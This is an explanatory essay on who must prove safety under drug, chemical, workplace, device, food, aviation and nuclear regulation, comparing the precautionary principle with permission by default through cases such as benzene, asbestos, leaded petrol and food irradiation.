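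The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, so Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that OSHA had to find a workplace unsafe before it could regulate. He argued that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe even though both carry some risk.

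OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. American administrative law ordinarily puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a regulation. Congress had departed from that rule in some laws on toxic substances but not in this one, which Stevens took as a sign that the ordinary rule applied. He also worried that, because employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit.

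OSHA had to show that the risk was "more likely than not" large enough to be "significant". It did not have to show that any given worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, so showing that the risk was probably at least that high could be enough.

OSHA had warned that such a burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens answered that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions wherever reputable scientists supported them. He added that it could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results were bad. Under this last suggestion, employers would have to produce evidence but not prove safety.

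Only two other justices joined the passage that set the "more likely than not" standard. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA had no power to make industry prove a safe level, but also wanted the agency to weigh costs against benefits. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally left the hard choice to the agency. Four justices dissented. A year later the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard and held that the agency did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, so OSHA still mainly had to show a significant risk.

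A case from the cottonseed industry shows how incomplete evidence can fail to meet that requirement. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance, and unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was. But as the U.S. Department of Justice recounts, the Labor Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could reduce.

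OSHA met its burden for benzene in 1987, when it again adopted the 1 part per million limit, nine years after its first attempt. It then tried to save time by regulating 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Most of OSHA's exposure limits still date from 1971, when it adopted existing industry and government standards wholesale.

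### American chemicals and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed about 62,000 chemicals already on the market to stay there. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. To order tests, the agency generally needed some evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would encounter it, and such evidence was hard to get without tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15 per cent of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data.

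For chemicals already on sale, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling it. Even for asbestos, which should have been an easy case, the agency spent ten years and reviewed more than a hundred studies before issuing a staged ban on almost all uses in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

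In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA was right to use the Toxic Substances Control Act against it. They objected that the agency had compared only two scenarios, one with existing rules and one with no asbestos manufacture. To justify a ban, the most burdensome option, the agency had to show that each milder option would fail. It should have started with the mildest, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits at every step.

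The judges also criticised the EPA for counting lives saved over only 13 years, then using the uncounted later ones to defend expensive parts of the rule. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives in that period, at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of them known carcinogens. This was a serious omission, because a ban that moves workers from one carcinogen to another may save nobody. The demand for proof against every milder option was harder to meet, because each option needed its own estimates of exposure, illness and cost for every product. The asbestos stayed on sale while the EPA prepared these estimates.

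Rothschild (2024) describes how scholars came to regard the statute as a dead letter after this ruling. The EPA could not ban asbestos even with a hundred studies to support the ban, so it had little prospect of banning a substance that had been studied less.

In 2016 Congress amended the law to remove the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge, without considering cost, whether a risk was unreasonable. The amendment also let the agency order tests without first finding a risk. For new chemicals Congress reversed the default, much as it had for drugs in 1962. The EPA must now make an affirmative finding before production starts, for instance that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. For chemicals already on sale, the burden stayed with the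 EPA.

Two rulings in the autumn of 2026 show how that burden works under the amended law. In 2024 the EPA banned 40 of 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit sided with the industry and vacated both the rule and the finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The EPA must start over, and companies need not comply with the old limits in the meantime.

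A 2024 rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Chemical companies argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had standing, the kind of personal stake that a party must prove before a federal court will hear its case. The lawyer Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under this law to survive a challenge on appeal. The challengers lost because they had not met their own burden of proof, and no court has decided whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. The ban does not cover asbestos already in older buildings.

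### REACH: no data, no market

The European Union took another approach in 2007 with REACH, its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. The requirements grow with the quantity. This duty, imposed by an article titled "No data, no market", applies to old chemicals as well as new ones, though companies had until 2018 at the latest to register the old ones.

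Registration places a burden of production on the company. The agency checks that the file is complete but does not certify that the substance is safe, and the company may sell the substance once the file passes. To restrict it after that, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk, much as the EPA must. Companies bear the burden of persuasion only for certain substances of very high concern, such as some carcinogens. After a set date, they may not use these without authorisation. To get it, they must show either that they control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

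By the 2018 deadline companies had registered about 21,500 substances, which gave Europe far more information about chemicals in everyday use than the American law had produced in four decades. But the quality was uneven. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it examined for the highest-volume chemicals failed at least one data requirement. Companies had often replaced a required test with an argument that it was unnecessary, or with results for a similar substance. Both approaches can be scientifically sound, but someone has to check each case. The law at first required the EU's chemicals agency to check only 5 per cent of files in each volume band for compliance, and the EU later raised this to 20 per cent. A company with a weak file could keep selling in the meantime, so in practice the slogan meant only that companies that filed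 nothing could not sell.

The European Commission promised to revise REACH in 2020 but had not published a proposal by the end of 2025.

### Routes round the developer's burden

Even where the law requires developers to show that a product is safe, it may let them meet an easier test instead. American law requires clinical evidence for many of the riskiest medical devices. Since 1976, however, a maker has been able to avoid full approval by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have entered by the same route, or been on sale before 1976 without any federal review. Differences can therefore accumulate over a series of comparisons, even when each comparison is reasonable.

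The DePuy ASR hip, a metal-on-metal implant, reached American patients this way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's claimed equivalence back through 95 earlier devices. The maker recalled it in 2010, after an unusually high number of patients needed a second operation.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had judged the most serious, and found that 80 of the devices had entered through equivalence and 21 through full approval. The recalls show that the easier route admits devices capable of killing people, but not that equivalent devices are more likely to fail, since the FDA clears thousands of devices a year by equivalence and fully approves only a few dozen. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine concluded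 that a process built to establish equivalence could not reliably establish safety, and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. The case for keeping it is strongest for small changes to familiar products, where doctors would learn little from repeating a full trial and the trial would delay an improvement.

Food ingredients have a broader exemption. Since 1958, a company has needed FDA approval for a new additive, and it must show with "reasonable certainty" that the additive is harmless. But the law exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, and the FDA lets companies decide for themselves whether their ingredients qualify. They may notify the agency, but they don't have to.

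Neltner and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, examined who had judged the additives safe in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Employees of the maker made 22 per cent of these judgments, employees of a consulting firm chosen by the maker made 13 per cent, and panels picked by the maker or its consultants made the rest. None of them were independent of the company. The study did not test whether the ingredients were harmful, and it could not cover decisions that companies never reported.

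In 2022 several hundred Americans fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and more than a hundred of them went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient that the FDA had never evaluated. The agency concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not meet the legal standard. In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of letting companies declare their own ingredients safe without notifying the agency.

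### The regimes compared

The table sets out each regime by who must show what, how strongly, and what happens otherwise.

| Regime | Who must show what | How strongly | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | The maker: that the drug is safe, if officials take up the file in time | Adequate tests | Sale begins on day 60 if officials are silent |
| US drugs since 1962 | The maker: that the drug is safe and works | Adequate tests for safety, "substantial evidence" for effect | No sale |
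| US workplace exposure | OSHA: that exposure poses a significant risk | More likely than not | Exposure continues |
| New US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The EPA: that there are grounds to stop or limit production | Some evidence of possible risk | Production begins after 90 days |
| New US chemicals since 2016 | The EPA must make a finding, using what the maker supplies | For unrestricted production, "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk | No production |
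| US chemicals already on sale | The EPA: that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Substantial evidence | Sale continues |
| EU registration | The maker or importer: data on hazards | A complete file | No sale |
| EU restriction | The authorities: that the risk is unacceptable | A scientific risk assessment | Sale continues |
| US devices cleared by equivalence | The maker: that the device matches an older one | "Substantial" equivalence | No sale by this route |
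| US food ingredients declared safe by makers | The maker, to its own satisfaction: that experts recognise the ingredient as safe | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | Sale is unlawful, but continues until the FDA notices |

Most of these regimes place a lighter burden of proof on older products than on new ones. The 1962 drug law exempted some medicines already on sale from proving that they worked, and the makers of a citrus-based drug took their claim to that exemption as far as the U.S. Supreme Court. The chemicals law left 62,000 substances in place, and device law allows new products to rely on their similarity to old ones. There is some justification for this, since use by millions of people without obvious harm is some evidence that a product is safe. But ordinary use reveals acute poisoning much better than it reveals a cancer that appears decades later, as the history of asbestos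 shows. Stricter rules for new products can also protect a hazardous old product from a safer competitor, whose maker has to pay for studies that nobody required of the original.

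## The precautionary principle and the presumption in favour of innovation

Drug, chemical and workplace laws each deal with one kind of risk. Supporters of the precautionary principle want a general rule for any activity that might do serious harm when nobody yet knows whether it will. The idea comes from the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which guided West German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that versions of the principle have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ over who has to prove what. Other writers defend the opposite presumption, that people may develop and use a new technology until someone shows that it is dangerous.

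### From Rio to Wingspread

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15. They declared that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Whoever wants a measure must still point to a serious threat, and a government may still refuse because the measure costs too much. Principle 15 therefore lowers the standard of proof for critics of an activity but leaves the burden of proof with them.

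The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials begin with the most complete scientific evaluation possible. If it gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the size of the risk, they may act. Their measures must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat similar cases alike, and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials may ban a product, but they may also fund research or warn the public.

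Officials must also review each measure as the science develops. Restrictions have no fixed time limit and can stay in place as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. If nobody does the research, a provisional ban could last indefinitely, so the Commission wanted measures to specify who must produce the missing evidence. The manufacturer can be made responsible, as was already the case for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but the Commission declined to make that a general rule. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. REACH later required chemical companies to supply data before selling their products.

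Two years before the Commission's paper, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on a stronger version of the principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also said that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Unlike the governments at Rio, they did not limit the principle to serious or irreversible damage.

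The Wingspread group did not say how strong the proof must be or what should happen without it. It asked decision-makers to consider every alternative, including not going ahead. Sunstein quotes a stricter version from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who called it "prohibitory". Under this version, an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm may not go ahead unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

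| Version | Who must show what | How strongly | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Whoever wants protection: a threat of serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | No measure |
| European Commission, 2000 | The authorities: grounds for concern. The maker: safety, where a law or measure requires it | For the authorities, a scientific evaluation, even if inconclusive | Sale continues unless the law requires approval |
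| Wingspread, 1998 | A critic: a threat of harm. The proponent: harmlessness | Not specified | Precautionary measures, which need not be a ban |
| Prohibitory | A critic: a potential for substantial harm. The proponent: no appreciable risk | Not specified | A ban |

### How the strong version can forbid everything

The prohibitory version amounts to the following argument:

1. An activity poses a plausible threat of serious harm to health or the environment.
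2. The evidence does not settle whether the harm will occur.
3. When both of these are true, the activity may go ahead only if its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.
4. The proponent has not shown this.
5. So the activity may not go ahead.

The word "plausible" matters in the first premise. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the principle all seem to require a realistic possibility of harm rather than a far-fetched one. The third premise is the controversial one. Its supporters can argue that a missed danger is often worse than a false alarm, and that the people who profit from an activity are best placed to study it.

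Sunstein objects that restrictions can also plausibly cause harm. If a government closes its nuclear plants, power companies may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Nobody can show that closing the plants poses no appreciable risk, so the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids closing them as well as running them. Sunstein concludes that the strict principle is paralysing because it rules out every option, including doing nothing.

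A restriction can do harm by depriving people of a benefit, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug, or by pushing them towards a more dangerous substitute. The second risk came up in 2001, when American officials were considering whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that such costs had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells in places where natural arsenic could exceed 700 parts per billion.

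Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle is paralysing, and that people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain, and they assume that nature is safer than technology. They also pay more attention to dangers that are easy to picture, such as a nuclear meltdown, than to ones that are harder to picture, such as deaths from coal smoke across a whole country.

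The paralysis objection is strongest against a principle meant to guide every government decision. Actual laws avoid paralysis by placing the burden of proof on one party. American drug law, for example, does not require the FDA to prove that delay is harmless. Such a rule gives a clear answer, but its defenders must address the charge that it ignores patients who needed the drug. Delay is difficult to justify for a cancer treatment and fairly easy to justify for a new food colouring, whose absence would matter little.

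In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel rejects several quick replies to Sunstein. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. This fails whenever the evidence against the restriction also reaches the minimum. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection is taking a precaution even if the drugs breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. A third reply is that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. But a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so it has a duty to avoid the harm the regulation might cause.

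### Two repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to keep a strict rule but apply it less often. The rule is Wald's minimax, which compares only the worst outcomes and which philosophers usually call maximin. Gardiner limits it to cases that meet three conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees matter little;
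- the other options could lead to outcomes that are unacceptable.

Jeffrey had complained that he knew of no account of when such extreme caution was wise, and Gardiner gives one. Suppose a company wants to brighten its sweets with a new dye that might persist in the body and cause cancer decades later. Nobody can estimate the probability of that harm, older dyes are available, and brighter sweets have little value. Banning the dye is reasonable, and it does not lead to paralysis because we lose almost nothing by doing so.

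When Gardiner's conditions hold, almost any sensible rule would give the same answer. Steel argues that such easy cases cannot show what precaution requires when the conditions do not hold. Most disputes are harder. Golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, fails the second condition because it could save the sight or lives of malnourished children. Gardiner's proposal answers the charge of incoherence but does not settle most of Sunstein's examples.

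It is also debatable whether unknown probabilities are the right trigger for precaution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by risk avoidance, the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. On that view, caution could still be justified if we learned that the dye had exactly a 1 per cent chance of causing cancer.

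Steel's own repair of the principle has three parts. The first, which resembles the Rio Declaration, is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The second is that people applying the principle must specify how much evidence is needed, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. The third, proportionality, limits those choices by requiring precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

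The version "if an activity might cause a catastrophe, ban it" is inconsistent when applied to nuclear power. It would require closing nuclear plants because a reactor might melt down, but also keeping them open if closing them meant burning more coal, which might cause a climate catastrophe. It therefore cannot justify the closure. A consistent alternative is "if strong evidence shows that a power source does serious harm in normal operation, replace it where feasible". Coal meets that condition because of its smoke, while nuclear plants in normal operation do not, so this version can justify replacing coal with nuclear power without also ruling out nuclear power.

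Steel's test removes the contradiction, but more than one version of the precautionary principle can pass it. One regulator might restrict a pesticide because of a single animal study, while another waits for evidence in people. If safer pesticides are available, both can be consistent and still reach opposite decisions. Choosing between them means choosing a standard of proof, which depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. The principle cannot place the burden of proof without that comparison.

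### Permission by default

The transhumanist philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle in direct response to the precautionary one. He asks governments to judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, to count the opportunities lost through restriction, and to keep measures proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. The European Commission could accept most of that. They disagree over the burden of proof, because More starts from a freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants to restrict it to justify doing so.

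The American policy researcher Adam Thierer defends a similar default, which he calls permissionless innovation: people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that these will cause serious harm. His favourite example is the internet. In the 1990s the US government let people start websites and online shops without a licence, and they created services that no official could have planned. He accepts restrictions in advance where the harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic.

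The case for this default rests mainly on how people learn. Nobody can predict everything a new technology will do, because much depends on how millions of people use it. When many companies try different designs, customers and competitors discover faults that no laboratory test would reveal, and each company can correct its own mistakes. A ban prevents this learning along with the harm. The losses from a ban are also hard to see, since nobody can identify the people whom an unbuilt product would have helped. If a product does cause harm, courts can award damages, regulators can order recalls, and customers can go elsewhere. If these remedies work, society gets the benefits early and the mistakes stay small and temporary.

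This argument is persuasive for a badly designed phone app, because users notice the fault within days, know whose app it is, and can delete it. It is less persuasive when the harm takes decades to appear, falls on people who never bought the product, or continues after sales stop. A victim who cannot identify the cause of an illness has nobody to sue. Thierer's exceptions cover some of these harms, but only if a critic can already make a compelling case, so a slow harm with an unknown probability may never qualify even if it does just as much damage.

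A second problem with waiting to correct harms until a technology is in use is that the technology becomes harder to change as it spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories, workers have learned trades and customers have arranged their lives around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

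The dilemma does not simply favour precaution, because early restrictions have to rely on the poorest information. Collingridge recommended a kind of trial and error that keeps mistakes small and correctable: introducing technologies in small steps, avoiding designs that are difficult to reverse, and spreading decisions among many people. This approach preserves the learning that More and Thierer value, but developers would also have to show that they can still change or withdraw what they have built.

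### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often list technologies that they say regulators restricted for no good reason. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner checked such claims for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged cases of over-regulation. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews, or national reviews if there were none, and then journal articles.

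They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence meant at least 67 per cent, on a scale borrowed from climate science. Their results break down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
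| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides the warning label on saccharin, the false alarms were American restrictions on food irradiation, the planting of extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. That year, a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base and killed one. It resembled the strain that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated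 people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

The vaccinations illustrate Sunstein's objection, because the precaution was itself a medical intervention on millions of healthy people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given the evidence available at the time.

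Nitrites show how a proportionate measure can avoid such a trade-off. They prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, but can also form substances that cause cancer. American officials considered a ban in the 1970s but instead made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a compound that stops these substances from forming. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of them. Hansen and Tickner count this as sensible risk management rather than over-regulation because nobody banned nitrites.

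Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed dangers, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. Their study shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are weak, but it cannot show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are those that critics happened to write about and 32 of them were left undecided. Of another 32 cases classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, four (one in eight) were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Tickner had also taken part in the Wingspread conference.

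The definition also sets a high bar, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm and counts inconclusive evidence against them. It concerns whether the risk was real, not whether the restriction was worthwhile. A government can lose more by blocking a slightly risky technology than by allowing it, especially if people turn to something worse. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power in a separate category because its opponents also had concerns about cost and radioactive waste, but Hansen and Tickner did not estimate how many people died from the coal burned instead.

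Most importantly, technologies that never reach the market leave little evidence about their safety. Nobody can show that an abandoned drug was harmless in use, because nobody takes it. None of the 88 cases is a medicine that failed to win approval, although Peltzman had estimated that the 1962 drug law was preventing about 25 new drugs a year. The opposite list also has a selection problem. Only five of the 34 case studies in the European Environment Agency's collection describe precautionary action, because its editors were mostly looking for ignored warnings.

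### Leaded petrol and irradiated food

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The makers suspended sales in 1925, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. Robert Kehoe, a scientist working for the industry, replied that nobody should discard a useful product on the basis of opinion about its dangers. A government committee spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research.

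The strong precautionary rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market. Critics could easily show a plausible threat, and the makers could not have shown that years of low exposure were safe. The cost would probably have been modest, since blending alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking. Under Steel's test, a ban would have been consistent if it led companies to use alcohol, but not if it led them to use benzene, another anti-knock ingredient, because benzene was also known to be toxic.

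Permission by default worked badly for leaded petrol. Almost everyone breathed the fumes, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison. The harm included small losses of intelligence in children, which parents could not trace to petrol. By the 1970s refineries and engines depended on lead, as Collingridge would have predicted. American regulators began to phase it out partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Between the late 1970s and about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, mainly because manufacturers stopped using lead in petrol and food cans. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

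Food irradiation is a better example for More and Thierer. Radiation kills bacteria and insects in food and can make it last longer. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found problems such as fewer surviving offspring among animals that ate irradiated food. The makers then faced a test they could hardly pass, because toxicologists normally feed animals large doses of each new substance in a food, and they could not isolate all the compounds that radiation creates. When they tried heavily irradiated food instead, the animals refused to eat it.

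In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. The FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and later fruit, poultry, red meat and eggs. Hansen and Tickner cite estimates that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year. They still consider the 1968 withdrawal reasonable, and they judge the alarm over irradiation to be false only for people who eat the food, not for workers who irradiate it. Many shoppers avoided irradiated food even after it was legal, so regulators were not responsible for all the lost benefits.

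If companies had been free to sell irradiated food all along, shoppers would soon have noticed any immediate poisoning but not a small rise in cancer, so someone would still have had to do the animal studies. The Commission's version of precaution suits this case better. Under it, regulators would have restricted the food in 1968, required research into the suspected harm, and reviewed the restriction as results arrived. But the success of this approach would have depended on who had to pay for the research. Companies had little reason to spend heavily on a product that many shoppers did not want.

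## How engineers and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable

A duty to prove that a product is safe means little unless someone specifies how safe it must be. "No appreciable risk", the test in the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, could mean one death in a century or one in a million years. Aircraft regulators, nuclear regulators and British safety inspectors have replaced such phrases with numbers. These come from accident records, comparisons with everyday dangers and, in one case, a decision by ministers about a group of industrial sites on the Thames.

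### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The maker of an airliner must satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable". Such a failure would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Its probability must be about one in a billion or less for each hour of flight. At the maximum rate, an aircraft that flew continuously would suffer such a failure about once every 114,000 years on average.

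The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on meeting the rule, traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of them resulted from faults in aircraft systems, which is one in 10 million hours.
3. In a new aircraft, all catastrophic system failures together should be rarer than that.
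4. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check the total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that there were at most 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each an equal share of the total.

The result is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the figure of a hundred possible catastrophic failures was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each could meet the limit while together they caused an accident every million hours, which was the rate from all causes before Concorde. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply it to electric air taxis over congested areas. However, these aircraft have almost no service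 record, and the number of ways they can fail catastrophically may not be close to a hundred.

The limits are 100 times looser for each step down in severity. A failure that could kill a few people is allowed no more than about once in 10 million hours, and one that might injure people no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

Besides meeting the probability limit, a design must satisfy the FAA's requirement that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so designers have to provide backups. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. It considers the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics infeasible to calculate, so specialists have to judge whether people could reasonably be expected to do what the design requires.

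### A thousandth of the risks people already face

For decades, American regulators licensed nuclear reactors without stating how much risk remained, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain its objectives more clearly. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes the resulting debate in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

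The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1986 that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours. For an average person living within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is one in two million a year. A similar goal for people within ten miles limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

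Many in the industry had wanted 1 per cent. The NRC thought 0.1 per cent low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but it added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant. The ratio is a judgment about how much risk neighbours should have to accept, whereas the aviation limit started from a measured accident rate.

To calculate a neighbour's risk, engineers must estimate how a reactor might break, how much radiation would escape and whom it would reach. They therefore often use a limit on an earlier event, serious damage to the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. People now treat this figure as a stand-in for the health goals, although it predates them. The NRC's advisory committee proposed it in 1980. An industry group defended it the next year, arguing that accidents as serious as Three Mile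 Island should be several decades apart across all reactors. With 200 reactors, the limit means one such accident every 50 years. The NRC left the figure out of its 1986 policy and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

The working limits are much stricter than the health goals. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, considered a plant that has a large early release of radiation once in 100,000 years. At one studied plant, a neighbour would have about a 1.5 in a million chance of early death if one of the most serious releases happened. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 1.5 in 100 billion, more than 30,000 times lower than the one in two million calculated above. But the health goals count only deaths. They don't limit how much land is contaminated or how many people must leave home, and a core accident could contaminate a lot of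 land and displace many people without killing anyone.

Operators must comply with detailed engineering rules, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. It does not make each operator prove that its plant meets the goals, because in 1990 it judged the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The goals also help to decide what the NRC itself must show. It must find a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost before it can demand a safeguard at an existing plant beyond what adequate protection requires. A cut of at least one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of core damage clearly counts as a substantial gain.

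### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks

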